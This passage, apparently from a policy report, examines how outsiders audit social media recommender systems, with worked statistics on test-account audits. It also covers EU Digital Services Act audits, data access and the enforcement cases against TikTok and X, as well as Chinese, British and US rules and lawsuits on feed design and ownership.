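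| Browser-extension panels | What appeared on real people's screens, and in what order | Paying participants and maintaining the software | Misses phone apps |
| Official data access | How far posts spread across the whole service | Months of applications | The company supplies incomplete data |
| Company-run experiments with outside researchers | Whether a change in ranking changes people | Long negotiations, and the company can refuse | The company changes something else during the study |
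| Internal documents | What the company measured and knew | A source's job, or a lawsuit | Whoever releases them chooses what to include |

### Test accounts

A test account, or sock puppet, is a fake user controlled by a program. The program opens the app, watches or skips videos according to set rules, and records what the recommender offers next. Auditors can create accounts that differ in only one respect, such as stated age, and attribute any consistent difference between the feeds to that factor. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of which accounts Twitter made visible, points out that automated audits also show how the system behaves before a real user's habits obscure it.

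Auditors need to handle their test accounts carefully. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once so that one test could not influence the next. It ran the accounts on computers in the country, with Kyrgyz as the preferred language. On TikTok, even looking at the feed can alter it, because videos play as soon as they load and the system may count that as watching. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes a way to collect the recommended videos without the system counting them as watched.

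Companies can make outside audits harder. Many early audits of YouTube relied on a programming interface that no longer offers the functions they needed. Earlier test-account audits of TikTok mostly used its website, so *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) presents a method for testing the user controls in the phone app. It warns that a control can have a detectable effect and still fall short of what users expect. If tapping "not interested" reduced someone's dieting videos from 20 a day to 18, a large enough audit would detect the change, but the user could reasonably think the button doesn't work.

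### What 10,000 views are worth

Suppose 20 test accounts watch 500 videos each. That gives 10,000 observations, but they are not independent, because the recommender forms a picture of each account and then keeps offering it similar videos. Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-account correlation, which is 0 if videos in the same feed are no more alike than videos in different feeds, and 1 if each account sees only one kind of video. The design effect is the factor by which the correlation shrinks the sample. With a correlation of 0.05, it is

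1 + (500 − 1) × 0.05 = 25.95

so the 10,000 views are worth only

10,000 / 25.95 ≈ 385

independent ones.

Suppose that 12% of the videos shown to 20 accounts posing as 14-year-olds are about dieting, against 10% for 20 accounts posing as adults. If the auditors treat all the views as independent, the margin of error on the 2-point gap is about 0.9 points, and they would report that TikTok steers teenagers towards dieting videos. With 385 independent views in each group, the margin is about 4.4 points. The true gap could be anywhere from 6.4 points more for teenagers to 2.4 points fewer, so the auditors can't tell which group sees more dieting videos.

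Having each account watch more videos hardly helps. If the 20 accounts watched 1,000 videos each, the sample would be equivalent to 393 independent views, and more watching could never raise that above 400. But 200 accounts watching 50 videos each would also collect 10,000 views, equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones. To detect a gap of 2 points reliably, the auditors would need about 200 accounts in each group, each watching 500 videos.

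In the audit of TikTok's comment sections, researchers created 25 accounts, trained them to look left- or right-leaning, and then collected about 60 recommended videos for each. At the correlation used in the example, these 1,500 videos would be equivalent to about 380 independent ones, nearly the same number as the example's 10,000 views. Auditors can estimate the correlation from their own data, and they should publish it, because a higher correlation sharply reduces the equivalent number. At 0.2, the 10,000 views would be equivalent to only 99 independent ones.

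### TikTok's treatment of polarising topics

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) examined how the feed changes for accounts interested in subjects such as climate change, vaccines and US politics. The researchers used a language model to control 68 test accounts, aiming to make their behaviour more realistic, and used the same model to label the videos.

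The audit confirmed earlier findings that TikTok quickly moves users towards popular, mainstream and safe subjects. US politics was an exception, as TikTok recommended a lot of it and the feeds drifted steadily towards videos the researchers classed as taking an "oppose" stance. Earlier audits had found TikTok pushing users towards right-leaning videos.

TikTok may have changed its recommender between the audits, but the researchers suggest that events in the United States may explain the drift. If more people were posting such videos, even an unchanged recommender would have shown more of them. To separate the two explanations, auditors would have to compare the feeds with everything posted on TikTok in the same weeks, which test accounts can't see. The number of accounts is also a limitation, because if each followed only one of the three subjects, 68 accounts would give only about 23 per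 subject.

TikTok has no general duty to answer an academic audit, but the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on large platforms, requires a public response to its yearly audits. X has responded to its first one.

### Evidence from real users and from inside the company

People in the EU have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and some pass it on to researchers. These donations can cover years of viewing, including on phones. Their main weakness is that the people who donate may differ from other users. If 10% of users get many dieting videos, and these users are three times as likely as others to donate their data, they will make up 25% of the donors. Recruiting more donors in the same way won't correct the error.

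A browser extension can record the posts in a person's feed, including those the person scrolls past. Epstein and colleagues recorded the feeds of 715 X users this way, and other researchers have used extensions to reorder feeds. Researchers can also use an extension to ask people about posts they have just seen, but the people willing to install one may differ from other users.

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) argued in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* that the best methods are the ones companies use themselves. A company can randomly assign huge numbers of people to different rankings and record what they do on any device. The report, written for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, proposed that companies use these methods to answer questions of public interest, such as whether recommenders draw people towards extremist material.

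Its supporters spent a year negotiating, mostly with companies' lawyers and policy staff, and asked for more contact with engineers. The US and New Zealand governments agreed on a pilot scheme with Twitter and Microsoft, but Elon Musk took over Twitter as the report was going to press. Even when a study goes ahead, its results depend on what else the company does, as Meta's emergency changes in 2020 showed.

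Internal documents can reveal things that no outside measurement would, such as TikTok's manual boosts, which a test account could not have distinguished from ordinary popularity. But documents describe a system at one moment, and a leaker who wants to expose wrongdoing may leave out the studies that found no harm.

### Researchers' right to data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain the difference in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Article 40(12), in force since 2023, covers data anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply to the company, which must provide access "without undue delay". Article 40(4), in full effect since October 2025, covers non-public data, which could include records of what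 the recommender showed to whom.

Researchers have to be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and study systemic risks, meaning harms to society in the EU. They need data access even for public posts, because nobody can read millions of them by hand. X offered researchers roughly the same access that any customer could buy for $5,000 or more a month.

Researchers apply to a national regulator for non-public data. Most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so most applications end up with the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, describes the process. The regulator checks the researchers and their plan, then sends the company a reasoned request. The company can ask for changes, for instance to protect confidential information, and the dispute may go to mediation. The regulator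 can end the access if the researchers stop meeting the conditions. When Matheson wrote its guide in 2026, the Irish regulator had not yet sent any requests.

Public data has been hard to get too. X accepted only 4.7% of requests, according to the European Commission's decision to fine it. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes how Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy group, sued X in Berlin. The group lost its first case because it had waited too long to sue. In February 2026 it won access to X's public data until the end of June, without quota limits, to study risks before Hungary's elections. The court confirmed that researchers themselves have a right to the data and can sue in their own country.

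In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promise of free access and faster decisions. Samuel's *X's Data Access Remedies* (2026) points out that researchers will have to apply to find out whether X keeps this promise. Even approved researchers can't assume the data is complete. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports the Commission's preliminary view that the two companies' procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. One check is to collect a few thousand public posts independently and see how many are missing from the official data.

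### The yearly audits

Under Article 37, every very large platform must have an independent auditor check its compliance with the DSA at least once a year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor. It must give the auditor all relevant data, which is far more than most researchers get. The platform then publishes the audit report, with sensitive passages removed if necessary. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the report includes recommendations, and the platform must publish how it will act on them or why it won't.

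For the first round of Digital Services Act (DSA) audits, published in late 2024, most platforms hired one of the large accounting firms. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI, a consultancy.

Two of the articles that auditors check under the EU's Digital Services Act are specifically about recommenders. Article 27 requires a platform to explain the main parameters of its recommender in plain language and to let users choose among any options it offers. Article 38 requires at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed. Harm caused by the feed falls under separate articles, 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks.

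Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compared how auditors tested compliance with the recommender articles. YouTube's auditor looked at recommendations before and after changing the settings. Facebook's auditor read the company's descriptions of its systems, examined one sample change and confirmed that users could reach the options. X's auditor, FTI, had to cut back its planned tests because the experts it needed were not available.

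KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round of audits, in which 23 platforms and search engines published reports. Auditors gave no negative opinions on recommenders in this round, whereas 13% to 25% were negative in the first, depending on the obligation. This time 70% to 80% were fully positive, and nearly all the rest were positive with comments. In many of the comments, auditors said that platforms still didn't explain how much weight each factor carried. Only 30% of opinions on how platforms reduced systemic risks were fully positive.

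KPMG audits TikTok, so it has an interest in this market. Better audit opinions don't necessarily mean safer feeds, because many first-round objections concerned missing controls and paperwork, which a company can fix without changing its ranking.

### How X responded to a critical audit

In the first audit of X, FTI checked, among other things, whether the company had met its duties to assess and reduce the risks its systems pose to society. FTI used public information and internal documents. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X was the only one of 19 companies to receive negative opinions on these duties.

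FTI found basic gaps in how X had examined the influence of its recommender, moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but couldn't produce the assessment. Under a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X left more borderline posts up but showed them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a way of reducing risk, without considering that the posts left up might add to it.

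X refused to carry out the recommendations on these duties. It said that the law was unclear and that the Commission was already investigating and might reach a different conclusion from FTI. For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO. BDO gave no opinion on the obligations under investigation, following guidance from an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. By KPMG's count, none of the opinions BDO did give on individual obligations was negative.

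The industry group argues that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen, but an auditor can still give an opinion on the evidence it has, as FTI did. When auditors skip these obligations, they remove a second check where regulators already suspect a problem. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows this, and notes that EY did it for Facebook while stating that the company had cooperated fully.

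Auditors again left some areas unassessed in the third round. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that KPMG gave no assessment of TikTok's protection of minors, and that Deloitte left out parts of its audit of the shopping site Shein, including how Shein explains its recommender and lets users change it. Some auditors do contradict their clients. AliExpress, another shopping site, rated its risk of fraud as very low, but its auditor, FTI, concluded that AliExpress had not shown that its safeguards against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough.

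### Static audits of a changing system

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) argues that such audits use the wrong tools for recommenders. The auditors follow a standard with roots in financial auditing. They inspect records, watch procedures, interview managers, ask third parties for confirmation and repeat some of the company's own checks. This works for a payment system, where a control that works today will still work tomorrow unless someone changes it. But a recommender keeps learning from new data, and the company tests changes on some users, so an auditor who checks the feed in March may learn little about the feed in June.

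The researchers compared the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. KPMG said it couldn't establish whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the year, because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the recommender. The other auditors reached more confident conclusions about similar systems without explaining how they overcame this problem. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two services have different users.

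Solarova and colleagues propose supplementing ordinary audits with long-running tests that use simulated users. In their example, one set of accounts poses as teenagers aged 14 to 17 and another as adults aged 18 to 25 with the same interests. Each account uses the service for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the auditors count how many advertisements match its interests. This helps check compliance with the EU's Digital Services Act, which bans advertising to minors based on profiling. The auditors could repeat the test after every major update and use the same measure on every platform. Ordinary audits would still cover matters such as security and complaint handling, which test accounts can't examine.

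Long-running tests would address the problem of timing, but the proposed way of reading the results is unreliable. Solarova and colleagues would conclude that a platform is profiling minors unless minors get significantly fewer matching advertisements than adults. Suppose a platform has stopped profiling minors, and their share of matching advertisements has fallen from 12% to 10%, with the remaining 10% matching by chance. With 20 accounts in each group and the correlation from the earlier example, the audit would usually miss this fall and wrongly conclude that the platform was still profiling minors. A better test would compare teenagers' accounts with each other. If accounts used to watch gaming videos get more gaming advertisements than accounts used to watch beauty videos, the platform is using their behaviour to choose advertisements.

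The researchers acknowledge that simulated users are costly to build, behave less like people than auditors want, and often produce results that others can't replicate. A company could also learn to recognise test accounts and show them a cleaner feed, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Auditors could check for this by comparing the test accounts' feeds with feeds donated by real users.

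### The companies' objections

Companies object that outside access endangers users' privacy. The concern is serious, because a list of videos someone has watched can reveal an illness or a sexual orientation. But many questions about a recommender can be answered with totals alone. Researchers can send their analysis to the company, which runs it on its own machines and returns the results without names. Knott and colleagues favour developing such techniques, though they don't consider them a substitute for talking to engineers. Somebody also has to check that the company ran the analysis on the right data.

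Trade secrets are a better reason to limit publication than to refuse an audit. The DSA already lets companies remove confidential passages from the public version of an audit report, and engineers can talk to auditors under a confidentiality agreement. Companies sometimes use this permission to redact broadly. For example, TikTok gave its auditor a definition of the "easily accessible" options that users must have, but the definition is blacked out in the public version. Since X has published its ranking weights, other companies would have to explain why theirs need more protection.

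The objection that disclosure helps spammers is strongest for the software that detects them. If a filter blocks accounts that send more than 50 messages an hour and the company publishes that limit, spammers will send 50 or fewer. Vetted auditors can test such a filter and publish its error rate without revealing the limit.

Companies say that test accounts are unrepresentative, and for some questions they are right. A test account used to watch only dieting videos can show that the recommender will produce a feed of such videos, but not how many teenagers get one. That is still enough to justify asking how often it happens. The company has the records to answer that, so if it dismisses an audit as unrealistic, it should publish the figure for real users.

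### Passing an audit without being in control

A company can pass an audit because the requirement is easy to meet. TikTok defined the main parameters of its recommender as "broad categories of signals", such as how users interact with videos. A company with that definition could quadruple the weight on replies and show users much angrier posts without changing its explanation. In its audit of Meta, EY let the company interpret ambiguous terms in the law, so EY was partly checking whether Meta met its own standards.

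An auditor can also confirm that a feature exists without finding out whether it works. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram's option without profiling didn't stay switched on, but Holznagel found no mention of this problem in EY's reports. An auditor who checked only that TikTok explained its recommendations would have missed that some explanations were false. According to research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok told test accounts that it had recommended 34% of their videos because "You commented on similar videos", although the accounts had never commented on anything.

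An auditor's positive opinion may suggest more assurance than the auditor gives. In its report on YouTube, EY wrote that it did "not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on how the algorithmic systems were designed, operated and monitored. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements.

Facebook's demotion failure, which predates these audits, would have been easy to miss in the same way. An auditor who read the demotion policy and the software's documentation and interviewed the managers could have truthfully reported that the control was in place. To discover that it had stopped working, the auditor would have had to measure the spread of posts that the control should have demoted, on more than one day because the fault was intermittent.

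## Requiring changes by law

A government can force a company that runs a recommender to make changes, because it can fine the company, take it to court or ban its app. X's auditor had no such power when X refused to follow its recommendations on systemic risk. A government can require six things of these companies, which affect different intervention points.

| What the company must do | Where this acts | How an outsider can check |
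|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Nowhere directly, but it shows others where to act | Compare the description with what the system does |
| Assess risk | Launch decisions | Ask for the assessment, its date and the data behind it |
| Offer a choice | User settings | Switch the option on and see whether the feed still follows the user's behaviour |
| Change the design | Signals, ranking weights, filters, interface | Use test accounts, and experiments run by the company |
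| Change the owner | Everything the old owner controlled | Read the contracts and test the feed |
| Pay | Managers' decisions about what is worth the risk | Confirm the payment, then look for changes in the product |

Laws that require disclosure, risk assessment or user choice leave companies free to rank posts as they like. Orders about design, ownership or money can change what everyone sees, so companies fight them harder. Such orders can also give the state more power over speech.

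### Disclose

Article 27 of the DSA requires nearly all online platforms in the EU, except the smallest, to explain their recommenders' main parameters in their terms of service. The explanation must include the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, it must let users switch between them from the feed itself.

This requires much less than X published in August 2026, since a company can describe its main parameters without disclosing any ranking weights. TikTok (2023) also offers a "Why this video" button for individual recommendations, though some of its explanations have proved false.

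China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, give the state more information than they give the public. A service that can influence public opinion must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of its launch. It must state what type of algorithm it uses and submit a self-assessment. The regulator published the first 30 registered algorithms in August 2022, with a short description of each. Users can learn roughly what an algorithm is for from these descriptions, but an outside researcher could not use them to predict what a feed would show.

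American governments are less able to require disclosure. A California law required platforms to report how they define and moderate hate speech, disinformation and similar categories, and X sued. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the company's freedom of speech, because it forced the company to speak on controversial subjects. A law that required platforms to disclose only their ranking weights might be more likely to survive a challenge, since a company could publish those numbers without saying what it counts as hate speech, but the ruling doesn't settle that question.

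### Assess the risk before a launch

Articles 34 and 35 apply only to very large platforms and matter most for recommenders. Article 34 requires a platform to identify and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, operation and use of its service. The law names four groups of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and security; and gender-based violence and harm to health, minors and people's well-being. The platform must consider how its recommender affects each of these risks and keep the assessment's supporting documents for at least three years. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, and gives testing and adapting the recommender as one example.

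A platform must repeat the assessment every year and before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Before launch, the company can still prevent harm from the new function.

TikTok Lite, a version of the app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in spring 2024, was an early test of the duty to assess risks. Users earned points by watching and liking videos and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for vouchers and gift cards. The European Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment. LB.ua's *TikTok виконав вимогу Єврокомісії щодо нової функції "гроші за перегляди"* (2024) reports that TikTok met the deadline and said only adults could use the feature.

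The Commission opened a case anyway. Its preliminary view was that TikTok had launched the app without first assessing the risks, especially addiction, and had no effective way to check users' ages. 444.hu's *A TikTok visszavonja a jutalmazási funkcióját az EU-ban* (2024) reports that the case ended in August 2024, when TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently and not to launch a substitute. Breaking that promise would itself breach the DSA.

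The case took less than four months, which is very fast for the DSA. The Commission was able to start by asking for a document, and TikTok was able to remove the rewards without changing its main feed. Changes to a ranking are harder to catch this way, because many small ones can add up to a large one without any single one triggering the duty. The Commission could narrow this gap by setting a threshold, such as any change that raises teenagers' late-night use by more than 1% in the company's own tests.

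A company can also name a risk in its assessment and then do little about it. Commission officials say TikTok did this with its main feed, listing some of the problems in its assessments but not analysing them properly or setting suitable safeguards (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

### Offer a choice

Article 38 requires an option that works without profiling, meaning without predicting someone's interests from their personal data. TikTok users who turn off personalization get a For You feed of videos popular in their area and around the world. China's 2022 rules similarly require either a convenient off switch or an option that ignores personal characteristics. They also let users delete the tags a service has attached to them.

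Compliance with a requirement to let users switch off personalization is fairly easy to check. An auditor can set up two accounts, use one to watch football and the other to watch cookery, and then switch personalization off on both. If football still dominates the first feed and cookery the second, the switch doesn't work. The auditor should also check a week later that the setting hasn't changed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice of a feed without profiling, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept switching users back to the profiled feed.

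But an option to turn off personalization may protect very few people, even if it works perfectly. Reportedly, about 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-personalized feed. Even if people harmed by the personalized feed were ten times as likely as everyone else to turn it off, only about 2% of them would do so. Teenagers rarely use optional limits either. The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement* cites an internal Meta document, shown at a trial in 2026, according to which 1.1% of teenage users used the daily time limit.

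The share of users on TikTok's feed without profiling, currently 0.2%, may understate how many people want an alternative to a personalized feed. Some don't know about the option, and a feed of globally popular videos may be dull. TikTok could test this by asking a random group of users to pick a feed when they open the app, with neither choice preselected. If 20% chose the feed without profiling, the current 0.2% would reflect how the app presents the option more than what people want.

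### Change the design: TikTok in the EU

The European Commission has gone further in regulating TikTok's ranking than any other platform's. It opened its TikTok case on February 19, 2024, and has dealt with it in parts.

| Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| December 2025 | Advertising transparency | Closed, with binding commitments from TikTok |
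| February 6, 2026 | Addictive design | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| July 2026 | Safety and privacy of minors | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| November 6, 2026 | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding of a breach |

The February findings concerned infinite scroll (a feed that never ends), autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment had ignored important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Its screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss, and its parental controls took time and skill to set up. The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks (including at night) and adapt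 the recommender. It based its view on TikTok's internal data and documents, published research and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction.

In November the European Commission turned to what TikTok's algorithm shows people. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which interacting with a type of video brings more like it, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Repeated exposure may lower self-esteem and worsen anxiety and existing eating disorders. TikTok has measures to vary the feed, but SCL reports that the Commission thinks they don't do enough to reduce how often people see similar videos. The "not interested" button may also fail to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to how long someone watches than to what they say they want.

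The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. In February TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to The Business Times' *TikTok accused of breaching EU online content rules*. In November it said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted how the platform works, as NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes* reports.

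TikTok can now examine the Commission's files, reply and propose changes, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. It has not made a final decision on either the addictive design or the rabbit holes. The European Commission (2026) still called the latest findings preliminary in a November 30 post.

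### Would dropping viewing time help?

Removing viewing time would be the most drastic of the November remedies. TikTok shows one video at a time, and people can watch for an hour without tapping anything. For them, viewing time may be almost the only evidence of what they like. Without it, the system would have to recommend popular videos or rely on the few likes these viewers give. That would probably break up some rabbit holes, but quiet viewers would also lose the woodworking lessons they enjoy, and people who like and comment a lot would gain more influence.

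TikTok could technically comply by replacing viewing time with a close substitute, such as whether someone finished the video or watched it twice. An order would therefore have to cover such substitutes and specify whether swiping a video away after one second counts as an explicit preference or as a very short viewing time.

To check compliance, auditors could run two groups of test accounts that never like, comment or tap "not interested". One group would watch dieting videos to the end, and the other would leave each one after a few seconds. If TikTok had stopped using viewing time and signals that stand in for it, both groups should get about the same share of dieting videos afterwards. As in other such audits, detecting a small difference would require hundreds of accounts.

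A test like this would show whether TikTok had complied, but not whether users were better off. Bedtime reminders also seemed a plausible remedy, but when a Chinese platform promoted them, late-night use rose by almost 15%. TikTok could give 1% of its adult users a feed that doesn't use viewing time for a few weeks, while outside researchers monitored the results. The Commission would then know much more about the remedy before requiring it across the EU.

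### Vague standards, speech and slowness

Lawyers complain that companies can't tell what the law requires. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok’s “addictive design” breaches the DSA* (2026) points out that the DSA neither bans nor defines "addictive design", and raises the question of how a platform can comply and still try to hold people's attention. A precise ban would soon go out of date, because a company could rename or rebuild the banned feature. The current standard does give companies some guidance, since the Commission named measurable signs of compulsive use that TikTok should have examined. But a company that measures late-night use by minors still doesn't know how much is too much, and the Commission could tell companies where that limit is.

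Publishing enforcement decisions would also help. The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, against X, in December 2025. Alexandre Alaphilippe of EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, asked for the full decision and did not get it. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) recounts that the US House of Representatives published it first, as part of a campaign against European regulation. The Commission had argued that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. This is a poor reason to withhold a decision that could help other platforms understand what counts as a breach.

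Regulating a feed's design may be safer than regulating its content. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) stresses that under Article 34 a systemic risk can come from a platform's design and functioning as well as from particular posts. An order to ignore viewing time when ranking videos would treat a socialist's videos and a nationalist's alike. An order to show fewer videos about sadness or body image is more delicate, because somebody has to decide which videos qualify, and software that can't tell encouragement to starve from advice on recovery might show less of both.

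The strongest complaint about the DSA is how long enforcement takes. TikTok's case had lasted more than two and a half years by November 2026, and the recommender has presumably changed many times since it began. Someone who was 14 when the case opened could be 17 before it leads to any change in the feed. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent 58 formal requests for information since the law took effect. These had led to 15 investigations, and the Commission had concluded three of them, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. Some delay is necessary to give companies a fair chance to answer.

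### Other orders about design

The European Commission also told Meta in July 2026 to change the "addictive design" of Facebook and Instagram, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). In the same month, it said TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users through the For You feed. This change is easier to check because it limits which videos are eligible for recommendation. An auditor can post videos from accounts registered to 16-year-olds and see whether they appear in strangers' feeds.

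The Commission fined X 120 million euros for its misleading blue checkmarks, its poor archive of advertisements and its obstruction of researchers, not for how it ranks posts. X had to submit an action plan. The investigation that the Commission extended in January 2026 is more relevant to the feed, because it covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of switching to a recommender based on Grok.

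Britain has set more specific duties for children's feeds. Under codes in force since July 2025, services whose recommenders pose a significant risk to children must keep pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and make some other harmful material, such as violent videos, less prominent. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Because the duties require filtering and demoting material, compliance can be checked fairly directly with test accounts. The duties also depend on identifying which users are children and labelling videos correctly, and each of these often fails.

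China's rules combine consumer protection with political control. They forbid algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending, and require services to promote "mainstream values" and "positive energy". From November 2024 to February 2025, the authorities ran a campaign against repetitive feeds, manipulated trending lists, unfair pricing and algorithms that put pressure on delivery workers. In September 2025, the internet regulator punished the large social platforms Xiaohongshu, Kuaishou and Weibo for filling their trending lists with celebrity gossip.

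The 2022 rules themselves allow fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is negligible for a large platform. Officials can also order a service to stop updating its content, which is a far more serious threat. They can act within days because companies have little chance of defeating them in court. But officials who can quickly order a platform to remove gossip from a trending list can just as easily order it to remove mentions of a protest, a risk that the slower European procedure avoids.

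### How the First Amendment limits design orders

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, limits what American governments can order platforms to do. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from removing or demoting many political posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) because those courts had not examined everything the laws covered. A majority also explained that a company exercises editorial judgement, much as a newspaper does, when it selects and orders posts by its own standards. A state can't make the company change its selection just to achieve what the state considers a better balance of opinions.

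The Court left open how to treat feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". A feed that gives people more of whatever they watch may not express any view of the company's, so the First Amendment might protect it less. Real feeds usually combine users' behaviour with the company's own choices. X's model learns from behaviour, but people at the company chose the very large penalty for reports and the boost for replies between friends.

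In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law that restricts personalized feeds for minors unless a parent consents. The court blocked the law's requirement to hide the number of likes from minors by default. It also said that whether a feed is expressive depends on facts about how it works, so a company that claims First Amendment protection for its feed may have to explain in court how the feed ranks content.

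The companies are still fighting such laws. Google, Meta and TikTok have sued over another California law, which covers "addictive features" for people under 16 (Holt, 2026, *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*).

### Change the owner

The United States has had more success forcing a sale than telling a platform how to rank content. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok. The justices relied on the risk that China could collect Americans' data, and did not decide whether fear of a manipulated feed would have justified the law by itself.

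The sale took another year. On January 22, 2026, TikTok announced a joint venture under majority American control. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% stake at which the law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary. According to the Atlantic Council's *TikTok's new ownership structure doesn't solve security concerns for Americans*, the venture is responsible for data security and content moderation, while TikTok's existing American companies still run advertising, shopping and marketing.

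*Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) examines two promises about the feed in the announcement. The venture has the final say on moderation, and it will "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on data from American users. Oracle, an American software company and one of the investors, will keep the retrained algorithm secure in its cloud. But ByteDance apparently still owns the underlying algorithm and licenses it to the venture for a fee, an arrangement that TikTok's chief executive described in a December 2025 memo.

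MacCarthy and Schonander see the licence as a loophole, since its terms might forbid the American venture to remove controls built for China. Retraining might also leave such controls in place. Suppose the code dropped videos about a certain protest before the ranking model scored them. American users would never see or react to the videos, so retraining the model on their reactions would provide no evidence that anyone wanted them. The venture would have to find the filter in the code and delete it.

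Retraining is more useful against a bias that the ranking model learned from Chinese viewers or from tampered data. Nobody has shown publicly that either kind of bias exists in the American feed. The arrangement is hard to reconcile with the 2024 law, which requires that a qualifying sale rule out cooperation with the former owner on running the recommendation algorithm. President Trump declared in September 2025 that the planned deal qualified, and in October 2026 Politico was still reporting on ties between the venture and ByteDance.

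MacCarthy and Schonander want the venture to publish the terms of the licence and let independent researchers test the feed. Researchers could upload matched videos, half of them critical of the Chinese government, and measure how many views each kind gets from similar audiences. They would need many uploads, because reach varies enormously from one video to the next.

The Atlantic Council doubts that even a complete separation would do much to counter foreign propaganda, because China already runs influence campaigns on American platforms. Ownership does matter for the most direct interference, in which someone orders staff to promote or suppress a subject, but a sale only changes who could give that order. American investors could favour their political allies, and an administration that helped arrange the deal might expect them to.

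### Pay

A fine deters a harmful design only if the company expects to lose more from the fine than it earns from the design. Suppose a company earns 15% of its turnover in the EU, and a harmful ranking adds a tenth to that income. The ranking then earns 1.5% of annual turnover each year, or 4.5% over a three-year investigation. The maximum fine is larger, at 6% of annual turnover. But if the company sees only an even chance of paying it, the expected cost is 3%, so the company makes more money by keeping the ranking during the investigation.

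After a final decision, the Commission can add a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for every day that the company fails to comply. At the maximum rate, a year of noncompliance would cost the company 5% of its annual turnover, more than three times what the ranking earns. Because these penalties can start only after the decision, a quick decision matters more than the size of the first fine.

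In the United States, legal pressure on platforms comes mostly from lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but judges disagree about whether it also protects recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), an appeals court held that it did, even though the plaintiffs said Facebook's algorithms had helped the militant group Hamas find an audience. The Supreme Court declined to settle the matter in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023).

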